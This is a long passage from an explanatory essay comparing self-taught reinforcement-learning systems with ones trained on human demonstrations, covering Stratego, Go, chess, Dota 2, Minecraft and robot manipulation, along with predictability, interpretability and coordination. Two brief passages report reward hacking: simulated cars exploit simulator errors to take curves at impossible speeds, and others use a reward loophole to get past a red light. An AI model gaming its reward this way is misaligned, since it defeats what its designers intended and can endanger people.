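MuZero was not designed for games with hidden information, such as poker. Stratego, a board game that resembles military chess, has far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. Bluffing also makes moves hard to value, because the value of a move depends on what you would have done with other pieces. For example, an attack with a strong piece works better if you sometimes make the same attack with a weak one.

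DeepMind's DeepNash, described in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reached the top three on the online platform Gravon, but the best human players were still stronger. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues later trained a program called Ataraxos from scratch for a few thousand dollars, as reported in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025).

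Unlike AlphaGo Zero, Ataraxos doesn't search during training. Its network learns by making moves more probable if they led to wins. With hidden information, that kind of learning easily becomes cyclical or chaotic, so Sokota and colleagues added a KL penalty like the one that ties some policies to a human anchor. Here the anchor is a player that picks a random piece and moves it at random. The penalty and the size of the network's updates both start large and shrink as training goes on. Relaxing the penalty too fast brought rapid early gains, but the network then stopped varying its play, learned little more and often became easy to exploit.

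A separate network learns from the self-play games to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. During a real game, Ataraxos uses this network to generate many plausible arrangements of those pieces, plays out its candidate moves under each and adjusts its choice accordingly. This took about 1.26 seconds per move.

Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* dates the decisive match to July 2025, when Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him and had three weeks to find a weakness. If the games had been independent, one of two equal players would win at least 15 of the 16 games that weren't drawn about once in 1,900 series. At the world championship the next month, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

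Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a similar result in an online strategy game with hidden information. They used self-play, with the game's result as the only reward. After a week of training on four graphics processors, their program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

These matches were against people, so they are only indirect evidence of how self-play compares with training on human games. The chess networks that copied stronger players played little better than those players, so a program that beats the best human by a wide margin would probably beat a copy of that human too.

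### What the successes have in common

All these programs could practise in a fast and accurate simulator. Sokota and colleagues designed theirs for about 10 million board updates a second, and the Generals.io simulator runs at more than 40 million frames a second. Speed matters because a whole game may reveal only who won, so programs need to play many games. Ataraxos played 163 million. The simulator must also be accurate because a self-taught policy will exploit any errors in it, as the self-taught cars did when they took sharp curves at impossible speeds. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

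The games also have an unambiguous outcome, and winning is exactly what the designers want. Driving has no such single measure. Sisask and colleagues wrote eight reward terms, which still left a loophole for getting around a red light.

Most of the games have two players with opposed interests. In these games, a copy of the program is a useful opponent because it is always at about the right level and exploits every weakness it finds. If the players take turns going first, such games also have a strategy that guarantees at least an even result on average against any opponent. The closer self-play gets to that strategy, the less it matters that the program has never played a human. There is no such guarantee when players have to cooperate and conventions matter.

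Learning from scratch doesn't require two opposed players. MuZero plays Atari games, which have only one player. Sokota and colleagues used their methods to set a record in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and to beat the best programs at *dou dizhu*, in which one player faces a team of two. But a high score in Hanabi doesn't show that a program can cooperate with people. Clubic lists bridge and Diplomacy among the games that AI has not clearly mastered. A program beat bridge champions in 2022, but only in a simplified version without bidding, which partners use to tell each other about their cards. In Diplomacy, where players negotiate alliances, Meta's program Cicero reached the top 10% of an online league.

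### How much was built in?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, disputed DeepMind's description of AlphaGo Zero as a blank slate. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) divides the sources of a system's abilities into experience and three things that can be built in: algorithms, ways of representing things, and knowledge. A real blank slate would have experience and little more than a simple learning rule. AlphaGo Zero's designers, who included the European champion Fan Hui, gave it the rules and symmetries of Go, tree search, and convolutional layers, which recognise a pattern wherever it appears.

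Marcus therefore took the program's success as evidence for building in the right structure. He contrasted it with DeepMind's 2015 Atari program, which was given no rules and no tree search. He suspected that DeepMind had tried that program on Go without success, though he offered no direct evidence. He expected AlphaZero's methods to work for two-player games with opposed interests, no hidden information and no chance, but saw little reason to assume they would work elsewhere. He also thought a system for both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than systems for either one alone had used.

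Later programs have made some of this out of date. MuZero played Atari and board games with one algorithm and fewer built-in rules, although it kept the tree search. Ataraxos and the Generals.io program succeeded at games with hidden information. Ataraxos also uses transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, instead of convolutional layers. Marcus had written that he would be "astonished" if a Go program did as well without convolution or something equivalent, but Ataraxos plays Stratego, so it doesn't directly test his prediction.

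Ataraxos also gives Marcus some support, because it learned from scratch but still relied on a lot of human design. Its designers split Stratego into arranging the pieces and moving them, built a separate network for each, and found that the two needed different training settings. They also programmed all the rules into the simulator, including the tournament rule against endless chasing.

Marcus's objection is weaker on the narrower question of whether a system needs demonstrations. The network that Silver and colleagues trained on human games had the same convolutional layers as AlphaGo Zero, and it played with the same kind of search. Both players had this built-in structure, so it can't explain why the self-taught one won. The paper's title, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, does overstate the result, because AlphaGo Zero learned without human games but still used structure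 that people had built in.

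## What does it cost to learn without demonstrations?

AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because every game of Go has a winner, so even two players who place stones at random produce a result to learn from. Random behavior is less informative in most tasks. A robot arm that moves at random, for example, will practically never fold a shirt. If only folded shirts earn a reward, every attempt scores zero, and RL has no way to tell which actions are better. The learner has to explore until it comes across a reward by luck, and this search can account for much of the extra training needed without demonstrations.

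### The combination lock

Suppose a task has 20 steps with two choices at each, and only one sequence of choices earns a reward. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, so a learner that chooses at random needs about a million attempts on average to earn the reward once. Until then it learns nothing, because even a sequence with 19 correct choices earns no reward.

If a person has demonstrated the combination, and a clone makes the right choice 90% of the time at each step, the clone opens the lock with probability 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or about once in eight attempts. This is poor for a finished product but excellent for a starting point for RL, because the clone succeeds about 127,000 times as often as the random learner and will have around ten successes to learn from after 80 attempts. With 30 steps, the random learner would need about a billion attempts per success, while the clone would need about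 24.

The designer could also reward each correct choice immediately. A single attempt would then reveal the whole combination, because if one choice earns nothing, the other must be right. But the designer has to know the combination already to write that reward. Rewards for intermediate progress, known as shaped rewards, are another way of giving the learner human knowledge.

RL can start from a low success rate. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) began RL with a model that succeeded in about 2% of its attempts at three groups of simulated robot tasks. The other attempts earned no reward, but the few successes were enough to learn from, and the rate rose to about 70% within 148 training steps. Over the whole benchmark, RL alone raised the success rate from 1.6% to 74.4%. On the 20-step lock, a 2% success rate corresponds to an 82% chance of making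 the right choice at each step.

### Using demonstrations to start RL

The most direct method is to train a policy to imitate people and then train it further with RL, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Fan. RL can erase skills that don't yet earn reward but will be needed later. Penalizing KL divergence from the imitation policy reduces this risk.

Developers can also keep the demonstrations in the training data. Many RL programs store their past experience and train on samples from it. Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD) (Hester and colleagues, 2018) permanently keeps human recordings in this store alongside the program's own attempts, so the program trains on some successes even while its own attempts are failing. *Mixing Human Demonstrations with Self-Exploration in Experience Replay for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein and Cosgun, 2021) cites results in which DQfD did better on Atari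 games than a program that only explored by itself.

Klein and Cosgun's own experiment went less well. Their learner had to steer around nine obstacles to reach a goal. It succeeded slightly more than 60% of the time whether it trained only on human recordings or only on its own exploration, though it reached that rate faster with the recordings. It did worst when trained on an equal mix of the two. The people had steered with a keyboard, which allowed only all-or-nothing moves, while the learner could make moves of any size. Klein and Cosgun suggest that this mismatch may explain the result.

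A third use of demonstrations is to start practice from situations along the demonstrated route. On the lock, the developer sets the first 19 choices correctly and leaves the learner only the last one, which it guesses correctly half the time. Once it has learned that choice, practice starts one step earlier, again with only one unknown choice. Each step takes two attempts on average, so the learner opens the whole lock after about 40 attempts instead of a million. It needs only one demonstration, and it never has to copy the person's actions.

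However, the developer must be able to put the system into any situation on the route. A simulator can load a saved state, but Duan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling*, point out that nobody can reliably restore a physical robot's joint velocities and angular momentum. Their method instead starts every attempt at the beginning of a demonstration. It tracks how far along the route the learner regularly gets, sets a goal near that point, and lets the learner explore from there.

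### What demonstrations save in table tennis

*GoalsEye* (Ding, Graesser and colleagues, 2022) measured how starting examples affect later practice. Its robot arm has to return table-tennis balls, fired at about 7 metres per second, to chosen spots on the table. During practice, the arm picks a random target, swings, and records where the ball lands. The program then treats that spot as the target, so a shot aimed at the far corner that drops just over the net becomes an example of how to land a ball there. The policy clones these relabelled shots, so it needs no reward, but a swing that misses the ball is useless.

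In simulation, Ding and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations a policy started with. With none, the policy never learned the task. After 20,000 attempts, a policy that had started with 10 demonstrations produced 2 good examples per 100 attempts, while one that had started with 1,000 produced 25. Accuracy also improved with more demonstrations, but the gains shrank as the number grew.

Recording human demonstrations at such speeds is a difficult engineering problem, so the team instead collected these demonstrations by training a first policy by RL in simulation and running it on the real arm. The shots only had to reach the other side of the table reasonably often.

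After 27 demonstrations and about 2.5 hours of practice, the real robot got 45% of balls within 30 cm of the target, compared with 36% when trained on the demonstrations alone. When the balls came from varying positions and angles, which made the task harder, it reached 40% after 2,480 demonstrations and about 15 hours of practice, compared with 11% from the demonstrations alone. Ten amateurs from a robotics lab averaged 36% on this harder task, and the best reached 73%.

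Ding and colleagues also tried learning from scratch in simulation. PPO, a standard RL method, eventually matched or outperformed GoalsEye after about twice as many attempts. Evolution strategies, another method, needed about 150 times as many as GoalsEye, and two other methods never learned the task. GoalsEye's 120,000 simulated attempts would take about six days on a physical robot, so PPO would need roughly 12 days and evolution strategies about two and a half years.

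A factor of two is a surprisingly small reduction. However, PPO also had human help, from a hand-written reward for touching the ball, getting it to the other side, landing it near the target and moving smoothly. Its early random swings might have damaged a real arm, which is one reason the team ran it only in simulation.

### Four game-playing systems

Learning without demonstrations can take a lot of practice, as larger projects show. OpenAI Five learned the team game Dota 2 by self-play. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) puts a typical game at about 20,000 decisions, each from thousands of possible actions. The team wrote a long list of shaped rewards to make it easier to work out which decisions mattered. A win earned 5 points, each unit of gold earned 0.006, and a hero's death lost 1. In a small test without the intermediate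 rewards, the program still learned to beat a hand-coded opponent consistently, but it needed much more experience.

OpenAI (2019) reports that OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 over ten months. Part of this went into developing the system rather than learning the game, as the team changed the program and its training more than twenty times. Berner and colleagues trained a new copy with the final settings in two months, using about a fifth as much computing power as the original. The new copy beat the original in over 98% of games.

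DeepMind's AlphaStar used extensive human data to learn StarCraft II, a strategy game of similar complexity. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, first trained it to imitate players in 971,000 recorded games. It then improved through reinforcement learning in a league of agents, some of which trained to beat certain others. Human data also guided this stage. Berner and colleagues explain that AlphaStar received statistics from human games, such as the order in which players constructed buildings, whereas OpenAI Five used fixed scripts to buy items.

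A second pair of systems learned to play Minecraft. To mine a diamond, a player has to gather wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to get stone for a better one, and continue through iron. If only the diamond is rewarded, an agent that starts with random actions earns nothing. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to imitate human players in online videos, then improved it with RL. The videos don't show which keys the players pressed, so the team trained a network on recordings by paid players to infer the actions. DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), used no human play. It learns to predict the results of its actions and trains its policy mostly on those predictions.

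| System | Human data | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 971,000 recorded games | 44 days of league training | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players |
| OpenAI Five | No games to copy; shaped rewards and some scripted decisions | About 45,000 years of self-play | Beat the world champions 2–0 |
| VPT | About 70,000 hours of video and 2,000 hours of recorded play | About 1.4 million ten-minute games, or 27 years | Made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |
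| DreamerV3 | No play to copy; rewards for 12 milestones | 100 million steps, or 58 days of play | Found diamonds, though not in every game |

The rows in the table are not directly comparable. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five played different games, and the table gives training days for one and years of play for the other. OpenAI Five also played a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of its 117 heroes. In the Minecraft pair, the system with human data practised well over a hundred times as long, but the tasks and controls also differed, so this doesn't mean the data slowed it down. VPT had to make a pickaxe that takes three diamonds, and it used a mouse and keyboard as people do, including to drag items around the crafting menu. DreamerV3 could craft an item with a single action and broke blocks faster than normal. The 58 days also exclude its imagined practice.

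Comparisons within one system are more informative. Baker and colleagues also ran their RL stage from random weights, and the resulting policy earned almost no reward. Vinyals and colleagues found that AlphaStar agents trained without human data were far weaker than agents trained with it. Both results depend on the learning algorithm, though. DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds from scratch, so one method may be able to handle an exploration problem that another cannot.

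### Practising on physical robots

A robot practices in real time, so it can't gather experience as fast as OpenAI Five, which played 250 years of games in a day. Practice also wears out the robot and may break something, and someone has to reset the task before each new attempt, for example by unfolding a shirt. Robot developers therefore usually start with demonstrations.

Demonstrations are useful up to a point. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) trained a two-armed robot to fold clothes. The robot succeeded 34% of the time after 30 hours of demonstrations and 84% after 120 hours, but did no better after 160 hours (82%). The paper attributes the remaining failures to distribution shift, meaning the policy gets into situations that no expert recording covers.

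Practice can supply the missing situations. The robotics company Physical Intelligence tried this on a large scale with a model called π∗0.6, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, *π∗0.6*, 2025). The company first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. It then fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of one task and let it practise. People marked each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes took over to correct a mistake.

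A second network learned from these attempts to estimate how many steps remained until success. With a cost of 1 per step, this gives each action an "advantage":

advantage = reward over the next 50 steps + value afterwards − value before.

Suppose the network predicts that a fold will take another 1,000 steps and, 50 steps later, predicts 900. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = +50, because the robot did 100 steps' worth of work in 50. If the robot had instead dropped a sleeve and the estimate had risen to 1,100, the advantage would be −150. The developers then train the policy to predict all the recorded actions, as in cloning, but with an extra input that labels each action as good or bad. When the robot works by itself, they set this input to "good".

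Practice more than doubled successful jobs per hour for espresso-making and for folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were above 90% on every main task except the varied laundry. Amin and colleagues report practice in attempts rather than hours, but the hours can be estimated from their time limits. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts at up to 200 seconds each come to about 33 robot-hours. That practice raised successful folds per hour by 50%. For cardboard boxes, two rounds of 960 attempts at up to ten minutes each come to about 320 robot-hours, and output doubled. Both are small compared with the tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations that came first.

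It is harder to tell how much the robot could improve without human corrections. In one test, Amin and colleagues trained it to stop folding a shirt with the collar facing down, and it reached 97% success. They attribute this to RL alone in the main text, but list 658 episodes with corrections in an appendix. The T-shirts-and-shorts result is better evidence because its practice data contained no corrections.

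The method may also help less when other teams use it. *Learning from Failure* (2026) applied it to a related model that had learned five tasks from 25 demonstrations, and average success rose only from 62.7% to 68.0%. Adding the paper's own technique, which generates corrected actions for failed attempts, raised average success to 88.0%. The experiment was much smaller and was run by a team with a rival method, so it doesn't refute Physical Intelligence's results, but it suggests that the gains depend on the setup.

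Other teams reduce the amount of real practice by using a world model, a network that predicts the results of the robot's actions. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) started from 40 to 200 demonstrations per task, then used feedback from a world model for RL. Average success on four real-robot tasks rose from 43.4% to 75.1%. *WorldSample* (2026) supplements real-robot practice with generated experience. It averaged 82% success over five tasks, compared with 56% for HIL-SERL, an established method in which a person steps in during practice.

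Robots can sometimes learn from very few demonstrations. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the person who steps in during training with automatic interventions, which become rarer as the policy improves. Its robots did better than policies trained to imitate as many as 20 demonstrations. The method saves human time but uses robot time, because the robots still have to practise each task.

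### Human time and machine experience

Data efficiency thus involves both human time and machine experience, and which method is cheaper depends on the price of each. Suppose, with invented prices, that an hour of demonstrations costs $50 and an hour of practice on a robot costs $10. A hundred hours of demonstrations would cost $5,000, so they would save money if they replaced more than 500 hours of practice. In a simulator where an hour of experience costs a hundredth of a cent, they would have to replace more than 50 million hours, or about 5,700 years. OpenAI Five used nearly eight times that much experience, so even at the simulator's price, demonstrations might have saved money if they had shortened training enough.

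The human effort needed to get demonstrations also varies. VPT's videos took little effort to obtain because people had already made them for other reasons. Human table-tennis demonstrations were so hard to record that Ding and colleagues instead used a policy trained in simulation to produce examples on the real arm. The first few demonstrations usually help more than later ones, because they can take a learner from getting no rewards to getting occasional ones.

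For robots, practice is difficult to separate from human time, because people have to help with it. Amin and colleagues still relied on people to judge the robots' attempts, correct some of them and set up the next one. Until robots can do more of this themselves, an hour of "autonomous" practice will include some human labour.

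## Can people predict and understand what a self-taught system does?

The simplest way to predict a Go program's next move is to assume it will play what a good human player would. Silver and colleagues measured how often this prediction was right in positions from professional games. Their network trained on human games ranked the professional's move first in 54.3% of positions. AlphaGo Zero's network did so in 49.0% after three days of training, and the larger network from the 40-day run did so in 51.3%.

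Silver and colleagues took the lower agreement and much stronger play as a sign that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". A gap of three to five percentage points is weak evidence for that. The larger network was the stronger of the two, yet it agreed with professionals more often.

The comparison may still understate the gap. The human-trained network learned from amateur games, and one trained on professional games would probably have matched more of the professionals' moves. The figures also cover only the network's first suggestion, and AlphaGo Zero may choose a different move after searching. Finally, the test positions came from human play. In its own games, AlphaGo Zero may reach positions unlike any in professional games, where an expert has less precedent to rely on.

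### Matching human moves in chess

Chess provides more detailed evidence. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) grouped games from the website Lichess by the players' rating and counted how often a program's preferred move was the one the person had played. Each of the nine rating groups contained about 500,000 positions. The paper left out the openings, which many players know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

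The study compared three families of chess programs. The first was Stockfish, with a limit on how far ahead it could look. The second was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, tested at several stages of its self-play training. The third was Maia, which was built for the study. Maia has the same kind of network as Leela, but each version learned from 12 million human games at one rating level and picks its moves without any search.

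| Program | Learned from | Best match with human moves | Rating of the players it matched best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, 15 moves deep | Expert-written rules | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, early in training | Self-play | 26.3% | 1100 |
| Leela, midway | Self-play | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela, strongest version | Self-play | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia 1100 | Games between players rated 1100–1199 | 50.8% | 1200 |
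| Maia 1900 | Games between players rated 1900–1999 | 52.9% | 1900 |

As Leela improved through self-play, it agreed with people more often, but its agreement rate remained about seven points below that of the network that copied people.

The larger difference is that Leela's moves don't correspond to any particular level of human skill. The midway version matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Even the versions of Stockfish that looked only a move or so ahead matched good players' moves better than poor players', so a coach can't learn how a beginner is likely to go wrong by weakening a strong engine. Each Maia did best on players near the level it had learned from, and the Maias were better than Leela at predicting serious mistakes. Adding search made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate, presumably because looking ahead rules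 out mistakes that people actually make.

Later networks have improved on this slowly. On a shared test set of 884,049 positions, *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 51.6% for the original Maia, 52.0% for Maia-2, 55.9% for Allie and 57.1% for its own Maia-3. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) describes a similar network that also takes the players' clocks as input. It scored 57.88% to Maia-3's 57.46% on Maia-3's usual kind of test, and 56.79% to 55.45% when the test included very fast games and moves made in time trouble.

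The clock mattered most when players had almost no time left. In a set of such positions, people blundered 11.6% of the time and a smaller version of the network blundered 11.4% of the time. When Dziwniel and Lu gave this smaller network the same positions with plenty of time on the clock, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%. Maia-3 does not take the clock as an input, so it has to predict the same average player whether time is short or plentiful.

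Nobody expects these figures to approach 100%. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang et al., 2025) points out that the same amateur may play different moves in the same position on different days. Tuning a network to one player helps somewhat. *Matilda* (2026) cites a gain of four to five points, although this tuning at first took at least 5,000 of that player's games. A newer method makes predictions for individual players from about 20 games.

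Matching the top move is also a crude test, because a network that assigns 51% probability to the move the human played scores the same as one that assigns it 99%. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) therefore also reports the average probability that a network assigned to the human move. But on the usual measure, the best available predictor of human chess moves is wrong more than 40% of the time. Any loss of predictability in a self-taught system should be measured against that accuracy rather than against perfect prediction.

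### Why the result is easier to predict than the moves

Some of the difficulty in predicting a program's behavior has nothing to do with how it learned. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on knowledge that people had programmed in. If you could always predict its next move, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. Its programmers couldn't always predict its moves, but they could be confident that it would win most of its games.

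Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, calls this combination "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he couldn't write convincingly about a mind greater than his own. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, explains it with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. Before each turn, you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. You would then predict the next move equally well for either program, but you should expect very different results from their games.

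Suppose your list always gives a total of 5% to moves that lose the game, because you can't see what is wrong with them. The probability that RandomBlue avoids these moves for 40 turns is 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13, so it will probably play one and lose. Deep Blue will avoid nearly all of them. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought had a 1% chance, it has probably found something you missed, and you can expect to do worse than before, whereas if RandomBlue plays that move, you can expect to win sooner.

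Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the qualification that people lose the ability to predict the moves "without machine aid". Anyone with a copy of the program can run it on a position and see which move it makes. This is useful for testing, but it covers only the positions someone thought to try and doesn't explain why the program chose the move.

Predicting the result also requires knowing what the system is trained to achieve. The rules of chess define the goal, but a driving reward can leave loopholes, like the one that let Sisask and colleagues' cars get past a red light. How a car drives matters as much as whether it arrives, so confidence in the outcome is less useful for driving than for a board game.

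### Move 37

The best-known surprising move by a game-playing program is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which neither Lee nor the commentators expected. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. The paper suggests that such unconventional play came from learning with little or no reliance on human games.

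That description fits AlphaGo Zero but not the program that played Lee. Silver and colleagues explain that this program, AlphaGo Lee, was similar in most respects to AlphaGo Fan, which had started by imitating human experts. The estimate of 1 in 10,000 presumably came from that imitation training, since a program that has never seen a human game has no basis for estimating what people would play. AlphaGo had learned what people usually play, but chose a different move because its search and self-play training favoured it.

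Other programs built with human knowledge have also astonished people. AlphaGo Master, which beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in 2017, had also started from human games. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". The second game of Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue surprised him so much that he accused its team of cheating. A program only has to find better moves than people do to surprise them, whether or not it learned from scratch.

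### What AlphaGo Zero learned, and in what order

People can understand a move they failed to predict if it fits ideas they already have. Much of what AlphaGo Zero learned fits existing human ideas about Go. Silver and colleagues describe games from several stages of its three-day training. After 3 hours, it focused greedily on capturing stones, like a human beginner. After 19 hours, its games showed the basics of keeping groups alive, building influence and surrounding territory. By 70 hours, its games were balanced and involved several battles at once.

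It also rediscovered joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals developed over generations. After 10 hours of training it most often played a weak corner move, and after 47 hours a sequence common among professionals. Later it more often played a new variation of that sequence. An expert watching it play at 47 hours would have recognised the sequence and might have concluded that it had settled on standard human play.

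AlphaGo Zero learned Go concepts in a less familiar order. In a "ladder", one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and the result can depend on a single stone in the far corner. Ladders are among the first things people learn about Go, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training, which surprised Silver and colleagues.

The order in which a system learns skills affects how to test it. A Go teacher who sees a student handle a complicated fight can safely assume that the student can read a ladder, because people learn ladders first. The same assumption about a half-trained AlphaGo Zero could have been wrong. Tests designed for people leave out skills that any competent person has, so testers have to check a self-taught system for those skills too.

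### Looking for human concepts inside the network

Studying games shows what a program does, but not what its network represents. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked inside with a technique called probing. Take a human concept that a computer can calculate, such as how far one side is ahead in material. The researcher runs many positions through the trained network and records its activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces for each position. She then fits a simple formula,

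estimated concept(s) = w · z(s) + b,

where z(s) is the list of activations for position s, and the weights w and the constant b are what she fits. If the formula also gives accurate estimates for new positions, the layer contains the information in a form that is easy to read off. Repeating this with copies of the network saved during training shows when the concept appears.

McGrath and colleagues found that they could read many human concepts from AlphaZero's network in this way, although nothing in its training rewarded human-like play. Many became readable at about the time its knowledge of openings was developing rapidly. They also used a second method, which finds recurring patterns in the activations without being given a concept, and people could interpret several of those patterns.

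A successful probe shows that a network contains certain information, but not that the network uses it to choose moves. For instance, a probe of ALVINN's network might have found the road even when the network was steering the van mostly by the ditch. To show that a network uses the information, a researcher would have to change the activations and see whether the move changes too. The result can also depend on which example positions the researcher chooses. And because researchers have to name a concept before they can probe for it, probing mostly finds concepts people already know.

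### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find ideas that people did not already have. They describe the method in a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Like a probe, it treats a concept as a direction v in the space of the network's activations, but it doesn't need a human label. For each concept it solves

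minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to the concept's constraints,

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Keeping this sum small makes most entries zero, so that the concept contains nothing irrelevant. For an idea behind a plan, the constraints come from AlphaZero's own search: the direction has to score higher along the line of play it chose than along lines it rejected.

Schut and colleagues then discarded most of the concepts they found. They checked that a concept was new by comparing the activations that AlphaZero's games produce with those that human games produce, and kept only concepts with something specific to AlphaZero's games. They checked that it could be taught by testing whether another AI system without the concept could learn it and do better at a related task.

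Finally, the researchers turned the surviving concepts into chess puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters. The players first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves in others, and then tried new ones. In one position, most players would continue an attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen to its back row to regroup on the other side of the board, which was the only plan that kept its advantage. All four grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying its play than before, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans.

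Comparing four players with their own earlier scores can show that such teaching is possible, but not reliably how much a typical player would gain. Some of the improvement could also come from practice, or from learning what kind of move AlphaZero tends to play. Still, the ideas were unfamiliar even to players at this level, despite centuries of chess, and a short lesson was enough for the players to start using them. Schut and colleagues suspect that many of the ideas combine known concepts in positions where humans are trained to think those concepts don't apply.

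### How human Go changed

Strong programs based on AlphaGo's methods became publicly available in 2017, and Go players began to study with them. *Computers and chess masters* reviews several studies of the results. In one, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of players' decisions had been fairly stable until then. It rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the improvement levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved more.

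Other things changed in those years too, but Shin and colleagues were able to compare Go players who had access to the programs with players serving in the Korean army, who did not. Only the players with access improved significantly.

Copying the programs' openings certainly plays some part in players' improvement. Across 300 years of human games, players' moves increasingly matched those chosen by a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, with a steep rise after 2017. But *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that Shin and colleagues found a marked increase in opening innovation between 2018 and 2021, along with better moves. *Computers and chess masters* adds that more novel play went together with better decisions. This is hard to explain if players were only repeating memorised sequences, although it doesn't prove that they understood why the new moves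 worked.

These changes also affect the forecasts at the start of this section. The figure of about 50% came from professional games played before people could study with AlphaGo Zero. Since people now play more like these programs, a professional today would probably guess more of AlphaGo Zero's moves. The self-taught program was hard to predict partly because it was unfamiliar, and that unfamiliarity wore off within a few years.

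### The effort of recovering an explanation

Copying people doesn't make a network easy to understand either. To find out what Maia-3 had learned, Monroe and colleagues had to train a second network that splits Maia-3's activations into 8,192 features. Many of the features matched familiar tactics, such as forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. Others made sense only after the team traced them to particular squares on the board. The team attributes this readability to the network's design, which handles each square separately, and used the same design in a version of Leela that learned from self-play games. None of these studies used the same tools on both a self-taught network and a human-trained one, so it is unknown whether leaving out human games makes a network harder to explain.

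Learning from scratch seems to make a system's moves only modestly harder to predict in ordinary positions. Agreement with human moves is three to five points lower in Go, and about seven points lower in chess when the comparison is with fairly strong amateurs. I expect most of the remaining difficulty to come from moves that are better than any people would consider, but AlphaGo Lee also made such moves after learning from human games.

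People can work out a self-taught system's reasons afterwards, but the conditions for doing so in chess and Go were unusually good. Schut and colleagues had full access to AlphaZero's network and search, an agreed measure of move quality, and some of the world's best players as pupils. Go players had years to study programs, could have them play as many games as they wanted, and came to no harm when a program made a baffling move. People who supervise a self-taught car or robot will often have only a record of what it did, and may need to decide within seconds whether a strange action is clever or a mistake.

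## Can a self-taught system work alongside people, and how much human data does that take?

A self-taught car has to act as the people around it expect, because if two drivers meet on a narrow road and one misreads the other, both may crash. This is not necessary in Go, where a confusing move can only hurt the opponent.

### Why self-play works against opponents but not with partners

In chess or Go, self-play can approach a strategy that is safe against any opponent. This is possible because these games have an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. If you play your equilibrium strategy and your opponent switches from hers, she can't do better than she would have by keeping it. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, you can't do worse than at the equilibrium.

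The argument fails when the players share an interest. Suppose two cars meet on a road so narrow that each must pull over to one side. They score 1 if both pull to their own right or both to their own left, and 0 otherwise. If a share p of other drivers pulls right, pulling right scores p on average and pulling left scores 1 − p. Copies of a program that start out pulling right 52% of the time will learn to do so every time, because pulling right scores slightly more. If they had happened to start at 48%, they would all have learned to pull left.

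Both outcomes are equilibria, and both earn a perfect score in self-play, so the training results can't show which one people use. On a road where 98% of human drivers pull right, a car that had learned to pull left would get past only 2% of them.

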